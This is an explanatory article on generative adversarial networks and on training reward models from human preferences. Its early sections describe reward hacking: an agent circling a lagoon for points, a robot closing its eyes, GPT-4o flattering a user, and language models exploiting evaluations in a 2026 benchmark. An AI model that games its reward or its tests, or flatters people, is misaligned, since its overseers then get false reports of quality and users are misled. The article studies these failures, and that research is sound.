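# Generative adversarial networks and the adversarial training of reward functions from human preferences

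## Agents, rewards and why a learned reward gets exploited

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained with opposing goals. The generator produces samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. Each keeps training against the latest version of the other. Since about 2015, researchers in AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend) have proposed training agents in a similar way. The agent takes the generator's place, and its reward comes from a second network that keeps learning what humans approve of while the agent trains. They proposed this because an agent that trains long enough against a fixed reward tends to settle on behavior that the reward wrongly scores highly.

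### How an agent learns from a reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats with a new batch.

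A simple example is a classifier, which computes an unbounded score $z$ for each input. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a human wrote a given text. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss than hesitant ones.

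An agent has no correct label to copy. It has a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for action $a$, situation $s$ and parameters $\theta$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to increase the total reward the agent can expect. For a language model the situation is normally the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and one number scores the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models this way, gives the core of the policy-gradient method in one line:

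$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The first factor, $\Psi$, is a number for how good the action turned out to be. The second is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely. So the training program samples some behaviour, scores it, and moves the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Usually it first subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, so that only better-than-average behaviour becomes more likely. This makes the updates less noisy.

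Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, gets its baseline by comparing several answers to one prompt. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ receives

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

in place of $\Psi$. With four answers of which one is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0), the right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method needs no separate network to estimate how well the agent should expect to do, which saves memory.

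In all these variants, the agent receives the reward only as a number. The update contains no information about why an answer scored well, so it reinforces a high-scoring answer whether the score reflects quality or a mistake by the scorer.

### Learning a reward instead of writing one

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but most tasks people care about come with no score, and a hand-written one can go wrong in ways its writer did not foresee. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that scoring points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going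 the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

One alternative is to learn the reward from demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted behaviour. Most people playing CoastRunners try to finish the course, so a reward inferred from their play would presumably favour finishing. But this method requires people who can perform the task well. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also points out that many different reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, so the method needs an extra assumption to choose among them.

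The other main source is comparisons. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour, say two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. This asks less of the person than a demonstration does, since one can often recognise a good answer without being able to write it. A reward predictor (also called a reward model) is a network that learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. The standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

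$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the predictor's scores for answers A and B. If they are 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$ that a person prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and gradient descent moves the two scores closer together. If people keep picking B, its score rises above A's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward predictor on such comparisons and then trains the language model to write answers that the predictor scores highly.

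According to Lambert, the reward predictor fills the role that the environment had in older reinforcement learning, but the designers now control it. This also makes them responsible for its errors.

### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this failure with an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess. The robot can earn full reward by cleaning the office, but it can earn the same reward with much less work by closing its eyes. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up does not help much, since it can then make messes to clean up.

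Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting errors in the reward function instead of doing what its designers intended. Let $r^\star$ stand for what the designers want and $\tilde r$ for the reward they built. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference $r^\star - \tilde r$ the proxy gap, and they count it as reward hacking when training shifts the agent towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^\star$. In chatbots, this often produces answers that are longer, more confident or more flattering than they should be. Lambert cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model congratulated a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Preference data that rewards being supportive over being accurate can produce this behaviour.

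Reward hacking happens because the reward the agent trains on is inaccurate. The agent may still score well on new prompts by that reward, unlike an overfitted network, which memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

### Why a frozen reward function loses

A reward function can be nearly right and still fail, because training does not sample its errors evenly. If a reward predictor overrates 500 kinds of answer and underrates 500 others, its errors can cancel on average over random answers. But policy gradient makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer, so after enough training the errors that still affect training are mostly in the agent's favour. This can happen through ordinary trial and error, without the agent having any notion that it is cheating.

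A reward predictor is most reliable on answers like those people compared when it was trained, so exploitation gets worse as the policy's answers become less like them. Wang and colleagues note that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions where that data was thin and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The agent also gets new attempts at every update, while a frozen reward function (one fixed before the agent trains) never changes in response. Amodei and colleagues described the typical reward function as "a static object that has no way of responding" to attempts to game it.

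Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward predictor with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small predictor and scored the results with the large one. They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small predictor scores highest.

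To say how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

This divergence is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed.

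As the KL divergence grew, the small predictor's score kept climbing, while the large predictor's score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the large predictor's score fitted $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Making the small predictor bigger or training it on more comparisons raised the peak, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons small predictors barely beat chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a bigger policy did not reach its peak any sooner.

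Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores would not explain the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Picking the highest of many noisy scores selects for luck as well as quality, so the score overstates the gain. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the noise has the same variance as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real, which means true quality still rises as the score does. The decline must therefore come from another kind of error. A model stood in for the humans in this experiment, so it is unclear how closely the numbers apply to real people. The shape of the curve is the important result, and Gao and colleagues expected it from any static learned model used as a target, including discriminators as well as reward models.

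### The usual brake

If the trouble grows with distance from the starting policy, an obvious remedy is to charge for distance. The KL penalty does this. Instead of the bare reward, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. A larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to home. The charge is heaviest for answers that the reference model would almost never give, such as the repeated text or sudden changes of language that Lambert lists among the signs of a run gone off the rails. Most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026.

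The penalty keeps the agent from moving far enough from its start to exploit the errors in the reward function, but it doesn't correct them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the large predictor's score as stopping early. At any given distance from the start, the agent scored no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

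More comparison data only slightly increases how far a policy can usefully be optimised against a learned reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves in a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log M$ brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises this limit by only about 2.3, and doubling the limit from its value at 10,000 would take 100 million. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the humans, the results fitted the formula closely.

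Some developers have dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese language models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 omit it. These recipes rely on verifiers, which are automatic checks of correctness such as a program's unit tests. Lambert considers verifiers much less prone to this kind of failure than reward predictors. They probably are less prone, but agents exploit them too. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models exploit the evaluation in multi-step tasks with tools. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the benchmark's exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. This single pair of models suggests a link between reinforcement learning and exploitation but doesn't establish one.

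The proof by Aouad and colleagues also assumes that someone chose the pairs for comparison in advance, knowing nothing about how good the answers were or which ones the agent would later have to choose between. Designers could instead have people keep judging the agent's current behaviour, including any trick it has just learned, and retrain the reward predictor on those judgements. A GAN's discriminator already learns this way, from the generator's latest samples. Can a reward function do the same for an agent, and correct its errors quickly enough that the agent no longer gains by exploiting them?

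## How a generative adversarial network is trained

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, and proved that under ideal conditions the generator's samples become indistinguishable from real data.

### The game

The generator $G$ takes noise, a list of random numbers $z$ drawn from a simple distribution such as the normal, and turns it into data, such as the pixel values of a face. In the original experiments the noise entered only at the first layer, so it accounted for all the variety in the output. The noise and the network together define a probability distribution $q$ over faces, while the real data has a distribution $p$. Nobody has a formula for either. Running the generator gives samples from $q$ but does not show how probable a particular face is.

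The discriminator $D$ takes an item $x$ from either source and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. One number, the value $V$, then scores both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. The first term of $V$ approaches its maximum of 0 when $D$ gives real items probabilities near 1, and the second when $D$ gives generated items probabilities near 0. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every item, $V$ is $2 \log 0.5 \approx -1.39$.

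Goodfellow points out in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that $V$ is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary two-class classifier, apart from its sign and a factor of two. One of the two classes is unusual because it consists of the generator's output, which changes throughout training.

Ordinary training aims to minimize a single loss. In a GAN, each network's loss also depends on the other network's parameters, which it cannot change. The goal is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which neither network could lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters.

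### One round of training

The algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues repeats the following steps, where $\theta_d$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the two networks.

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors and run them through the generator to get $m$ generated items. Draw $m$ real items from the training data.
2. Run the discriminator on all $2m$ items and take one gradient step in $\theta_d$ that raises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \left[\log D(x_i) + \log(1 - D(G(z_i)))\right]$.
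3. Do both of these $k$ times in all.
4. Draw $m$ new noise vectors. Leave the discriminator alone and take one gradient step in $\theta_g$ that lowers $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log(1 - D(G(z_i)))$.
5. Return to step 1 with the changed generator.

Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step ($k = 1$), the choice that needs the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would take far too much computation and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset. A few steps are enough if the generator changes slowly, because the discriminator then stays close to its optimum. By late 2016 many researchers recommended giving one network more steps than the other, but in his tutorial Goodfellow preferred updating both networks at once, one step each.

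In a GAN, the generated examples get harder for the discriminator to reject as the generator improves. This is an important difference from noise-contrastive estimation, an earlier method that also trains a model by having it separate data from noise, but uses a fixed source of noise. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, learning with that method slows dramatically once the model is approximately right about even a small subset of the variables. Presumably the fixed noise has become too easy to reject by then.

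### The best discriminator for a given generator

Suppose the generator stands still while the discriminator trains to its optimum. Written as a sum over all possible items (an integral, if the data are continuous), the value is

$$V = \sum_x \left[\, p(x) \log D(x) + q(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\right]$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose $D(x)$ separately for each $x$, so it is enough to maximise one term of the sum. Write $y$ for $D(x)$. The derivative of $p \log y + q \log(1 - y)$ is $p/y - q/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = p/(p+q)$. The expression is concave in $y$, so this point is the maximum:

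$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Rearranging gives the density ratio, $p(x)/q(x) = D^*(x)/(1 - D^*(x))$. If $D^*$ is 0.9 for some face, that face is nine times as probable under the data as under the generator. A classifier can estimate this ratio from samples, without a formula for $p$ or $q$. The tutorial describes estimating the ratio this way as the key approximation in GANs. The estimate can be inaccurate because the classifier can overfit or underfit.

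The ratio measures how common an item is in the data relative to the generator's output, not how good it is. A blurred face gets a low $D^*$ only if blurred faces are rarer in the data than in the generator's output. If a tenth of the faces in the dataset are blurred, the ideal generator also blurs a tenth of its faces.

### What the generator then minimises

Putting $D^*$ back into the value shows what the generator is up against when the discriminator is always at its best:

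$$V(D^*, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right]$$

Let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the distribution halfway between the two. Then $p/(p+q)$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot p/m$, and its logarithm is $-\log 2 + \log(p/m)$. The same holds for $q$. The two $-\log 2$ terms add up to $-\log 4$, and what remains is a pair of KL divergences:

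$$V(D^*, G) = -\log 4 + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p, q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of those two KL divergences. It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no items in common. So the lowest value the generator can reach is $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, and only by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

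### An example with two outcomes

Suppose only two items are possible, A and B. The real data are 80% A and 20% B, and the generator starts the other way round, with 20% A and 80% B. The best discriminator outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$ for A and $0.2/(0.2+0.8) = 0.2$ for B. The value is

$$V = \underbrace{0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2}_{\text{real items}} + \underbrace{0.2 \log 0.2 + 0.8 \log 0.8}_{\text{generated items}} \approx -1.00$$

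and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $(-1.00 + 1.39)/2 \approx 0.19$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The generator is updated next. Each A it produces contributes $\log(1 - 0.8) \approx -1.61$ to its average loss, and each B contributes $\log(1 - 0.2) \approx -0.22$. The loss therefore falls by about 0.014 for every percentage point of output that moves from B to A.

If the discriminator stayed frozen, that calculation would never change, and the generator would end up producing nothing but A. That overshoots the data in the same way that an agent overshoots what people want when it trains too long against a frozen reward. Retraining the discriminator changes the calculation along the way:

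| Generator's share of A / B | $D^*$ on A | $D^*$ on B | Value | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.28 | 0.05 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.44 | 1.00 | −1.24 | 0.07 |

The discriminator's score for A exceeds its score for B by less as the generator approaches the data. If the generator produces A too often, as in the last row, the retrained discriminator scores B above A, and the generator can lower its loss by producing B more often. At 80% A the two distributions match, so $D^* = p/(p+p) = 0.5$ for both items, and the generator cannot lower its loss by producing more of either one.

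If the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, that is evidence that the generator's distribution matches the data distribution only if the discriminator is close to its optimum. A discriminator that has learned nothing may also output 0.5 everywhere.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The generator in this example could set its two probabilities directly, and the convergence theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues likewise assumes that training can adjust $q$ directly. Under the theorem, $q$ converges to $p$ if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update is a sufficiently small step that improves the generator's objective. The proof uses the fact that, for any fixed discriminator, $V$ is a linear function of $q$, up to a constant. The maximum of these functions over all discriminators is convex, or bowl-shaped,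 so small downhill steps cannot get stuck above its minimum.

Actual training adjusts $\theta_g$, and the value is not generally convex in the parameters of a neural network. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) write in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the loss used in practice pushes individual generated samples across the discriminator's decision boundary and does not adjust the density $q$ directly. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that training therefore lacks a theoretical guarantee, but noted that neural networks do well in practice without one. But GAN training can oscillate, or collapse onto a few kinds of output.

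"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) offered modest experimental evidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues trained GANs on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs. A GAN doesn't provide probabilities for test images, so they estimated these by placing a bell-shaped curve around each generated sample and adding the curves up. By this measure, the GAN did better than three earlier models on digits (225, against 214 for the next best) and came second on faces (2,057, against 2,110 for the best). They warned that the estimate was noisy and performed poorly in high dimensions, and claimed only that the GAN's samples were competitive with those of the better existing models.

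### The loss that practice uses

In practice, the generator's loss in the game above saturates early in training, when the generated images are obviously fake and the discriminator confidently rejects them. The discriminator's output is $D = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is its unbounded score. The slope of $\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$. For a fake with $D = 0.01$, the slope has size 0.01, so the generator gets almost no gradient when it has the most to learn.

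Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which amounts to minimising

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

This is the non-saturating loss. Its slope with respect to $s$ is $-(1 - D)$, which has size 0.99 for the same fake, 99 times as steep as the original loss. Both losses push the score of every generated sample upwards, but the original loss gives most weight to samples the discriminator already classifies as real, while the non-saturating loss gives most weight to those it classifies as fake.

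According to Goodfellow's tutorial, the only motivation for the change is to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. The change does not move the equilibrium, but the generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, so no single value function describes the game. The Jensen–Shannon result therefore applies to the original game and only approximately explains GAN training in practice.

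The non-saturating loss was still in use in 2026. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained a text-to-image generator with it. Another current choice is the relativistic loss, which scores a real and a generated sample together. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, train the discriminator on

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{generated}})\right]$$

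and train the generator on the same expression with the two scores swapped. The discriminator's half is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss for reward predictors, with the real sample as the preferred item in every pair.

### How the data reach the generator

No real sample ever enters the generator's update. By the chain rule, with $x = G(z)$ for the generated item, the gradient of its loss is a product of three factors:

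$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial \theta_g} = \frac{\partial L_G}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_g}$$

The first factor in the generator's gradient depends on how the discriminator scored the generated item. The second gives the direction in which to change the item to raise that score, and the third converts this into a change in the generator's parameters. Under the original and non-saturating losses, real images influence the generator only through their effect on the discriminator's parameters. The relativistic loss also uses a real sample's score, but not its pixels. If the discriminator does not detect some regularity in the data, the generator cannot learn it. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this indirect influence may also help, since training does not copy pieces of the real images straight into the generator.

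The middle factor contains a lot of information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and the discriminator's gradient shows whether to raise or lower each one and how strongly the change would affect the discriminator's output. In contrast, an agent trained by policy gradient receives only a single score for its whole answer, such as 0.3.

This works because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. According to the tutorial, a GAN that relies on standard backpropagation (the chain-rule calculation above) cannot have a generator with discrete outputs. For text, therefore, the discriminator's output usually has to serve as a reward for the generator, which is the policy.

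### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a November survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives three practical advantages over GANs: training is a stable regression problem, the models cover more of the variety in the data, and they are easy to steer with text or other conditions. Lin and colleagues at ByteDance attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability. When they tried adversarial training from scratch with a standard transformer, the architecture behind most large models, training diverged.

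GANs still generate images faster than diffusion models, because a generator needs only one pass through its network to make an image. The original diffusion sampler needed 1,000 steps, each a full pass through a large network, and later samplers need tens.

Researchers usually compare image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A fixed image-recognition network computes features of generated and real images, and the FID measures how much the statistics of the two sets differ, so lower is better. The standard test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained a GAN from scratch that reached 2.18 in a single pass, against 3.43 for the best one-pass diffusion-type model in their comparison. The best many-step model they listed, which used 250 steps with two passes each, reached 1.35. Lin and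 colleagues reached 1.94 with a single pass through a 112-layer network by adding a penalty that discourages the generator from moving each noise vector further than necessary.

GANs no longer lead even in one-pass generation. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues reached an FID of 1.19 without a discriminator. They first trained a network to restore noisy images, then adjusted it so that its outputs matched real images in the feature space of fixed recognition networks. FID scores need some caution because a model can be trained against this fixed measure. Park and colleagues excluded from their comparison a model that scored 0.72 after directly optimising an FID-like distance.

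Many developers now train a diffusion model first and then use a discriminator to make it faster. Li and colleagues' text-to-image generator starts from the weights of the diffusion model SDXL, so it has already learned much about images before adversarial training begins. After training with an adversarial loss and a regularising penalty on the discriminator, it produces an image in one pass and gets a better FID than the original SDXL, which takes many steps. Relying on an adversarial loss is unusual at this scale, where such losses normally only supplement the main training objective.

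The same approach has also been applied to audio and video. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of music and sound generators trained in three stages: ordinary training, a short distillation stage to reduce the number of steps, and adversarial training on real recordings. The largest model produces up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of audio in under two seconds on a data-centre chip. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (ByteDance, 2025) turned a slow video diffusion model into one that generates each compressed frame in a single pass, fast enough for a user to steer the video as it plays.

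A discriminator can also improve a model without making it faster. Flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models, normally train on squared error, which is a fixed criterion. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a model that had been trained this way and continued training it with a learned discriminator instead. Its FID on ImageNet fell from 8.26 to 3.63. The gain was smaller, from 2.06 to 1.53, with guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the class label or prompt during sampling.

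GANs are still used as one loss among several in the networks that compress images and sound for larger models. A penalty on pixel error alone tends to favour blurry averages, and a discriminator can learn to reject blur. The image compressor in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains with a weight of 1.0 on pixel error, 0.1 on a measure of perceived similarity and 0.5 on the adversarial loss. The speech compressor in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) has eight discriminators, each working at a different time and frequency resolution. The weight on its fixed reconstruction losses decays exponentially, so it relies more on the discriminators as training goes on. Instead of using the usual generator loss, the compressor learns to make reconstructed speech produce the same internal activations in the discriminators as the real recording does. Its developers chose this loss because it becomes more demanding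 as the discriminators train.

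## Why GAN training oscillates or collapses, and what steadies it

The training instability that made GANs lose ground to diffusion models includes several different faults. The two networks can circle the solution without reaching it. The discriminator can become so accurate that the generator learns nothing from it, or it can memorise its training images. The generator can also fail to reproduce most of the variety in the data. A remedy for one fault often does not fix another.

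### Circling the solution

The simplest game with the first fault uses two numbers in place of two networks. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. The derivative of $xy$ is $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$, so if both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment, the new values are

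$$x' = x - h y, \qquad y' = y + h x$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1 + h^2$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't reverse it. With $h = 0.01$, the distance grows by only 0.5% in 100 steps, but the players complete only a sixth of a turn around the solution. If the players update alternately instead of simultaneously, they go round a closed loop and get no closer.

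Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed that a very small GAN behaves the same way. In their example, which they call the Dirac-GAN, all the real data sits at the point 0 on a line and the generator puts all its samples at one point $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, so its only parameter is the slope $\psi$. Close to the solution $\theta = \psi = 0$, a simultaneous step on the original GAN loss gives

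$$\theta' \approx \theta + \tfrac{h}{2}\psi, \qquad \psi' \approx \psi - \tfrac{h}{2}\theta$$

Apart from a sign, this is the $xy$ game with half the step size. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates increase the distance at every step, from any starting point and at any learning rate. With alternating updates, they observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence in their experiments.

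Suppose the generator's point starts to the left of the data. The discriminator learns to score points further right as more realistic, and its slope pushes the generator to the right. The slope keeps growing while the generator is on the left, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side. Nothing in the loss flattens the discriminator once the generator is correct, because every slope gives the discriminator the same loss when $\theta = 0$.

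An earlier proof guaranteed convergence near the solution for distributions that spread over the whole space of possible data. This doesn't cover real images. Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, so real images occupy something like a thin surface within the space of all pixel values. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the discriminator's slope in directions pointing off this surface behaves like $\psi$, and that this explains much of the oscillation people see in practice.

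### When the discriminator is too accurate

Thin surfaces cause a second problem, analysed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017). A generator that turns 64 random numbers into a 256-by-256 colour image can only reach a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a space of 196,608. Two surfaces this thin normally meet in a negligible set of points, if they meet at all, much as two curves drawn on a page usually cross only at isolated points. A powerful enough discriminator can then separate real from generated images perfectly, with an output of 1 all around the real images and 0 all around the generated ones. Its gradient with respect to the image is therefore zero in both regions, which gives the generator no information about which way to move.

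The Jensen–Shannon divergence is no help here, because it stays at its maximum whether the generated images are almost right or hopeless.

To check this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples looked remarkably good. As the discriminator approached its optimum, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates, leaving the generator almost nothing to learn from.

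The non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, only partly fixes this. Its gradient is $-\nabla D / D$. A perfect discriminator makes both $D$ and $\nabla D$ zero on generated images, so in practice the generator follows the ratio of two small errors. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with this loss, the gradients grew large and noisy, and the resulting updates made the samples noticeably worse, except when the generator had already converged.

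They also worked out what this loss minimises. For distributions that do overlap, with an optimal discriminator, a generator update follows the gradient of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p, q)$$

where $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ the generator's. The Jensen–Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term averages over the generator's own samples. It is very large if the generator produces images that the data lacks, but it hardly changes if the generator leaves out images that the data contains. This fits the common observation that GANs make sharp images with too little variety.

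### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster in the data, such as all the pictures of one breed of dog. In mode collapse, the generator covers only a few modes. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a small GAN on points in a plane that form a ring of eight clusters. The generator kept moving around the ring, putting nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time.

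A generator that collapses onto one cluster of the data doesn't stay there. Suppose all its samples are on cluster A, which holds an eighth of the data. The best discriminator outputs $\tfrac{1/8}{1/8 + 1} \approx 0.11$ on A and 1 on the other seven clusters. Nearby samples receive nearly the same gradient, so they leave A together, say for cluster B. After retraining, the discriminator outputs 0.11 on B and 1 on A, and the samples move again.

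Each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting every sample on the single highest-scoring point, so Metz and colleagues describe each update as a partial collapse. A generator that could set its probabilities directly would avoid this by shifting one percentage point of its output at a time and letting the discriminator update after each shift, but a neural network moves whole groups of samples together.

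*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) found that a collapsed generator can get stuck even if the discriminator is always optimal rather than lagging behind. Suppose the data consists of two points and the generator produces two samples, which training can move. The paper uses half the usual GAN value as the loss, so a perfect match, with one sample on each data point, has a loss of −0.69. If both samples sit on the same data point, the loss is −0.48. To reach the perfect match, one sample must cross the empty space between the points, where the loss rises to −0.35. Gradient descent won't move the sample across because it only lowers the loss.

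With $n$ data points there are $n^n - n!$ of these traps, or about 10 billion for $n = 10$. The original convergence theorem does not account for them because the loss is convex in the generator's probabilities but not in the positions of individual samples.

### A discriminator that memorises

A discriminator trained on too few real images can memorize them. It may then reject all other images, even realistic ones, so that its score no longer depends on how realistic an image is. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) report in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that too little data typically leads to this overfitting, which then makes training diverge.

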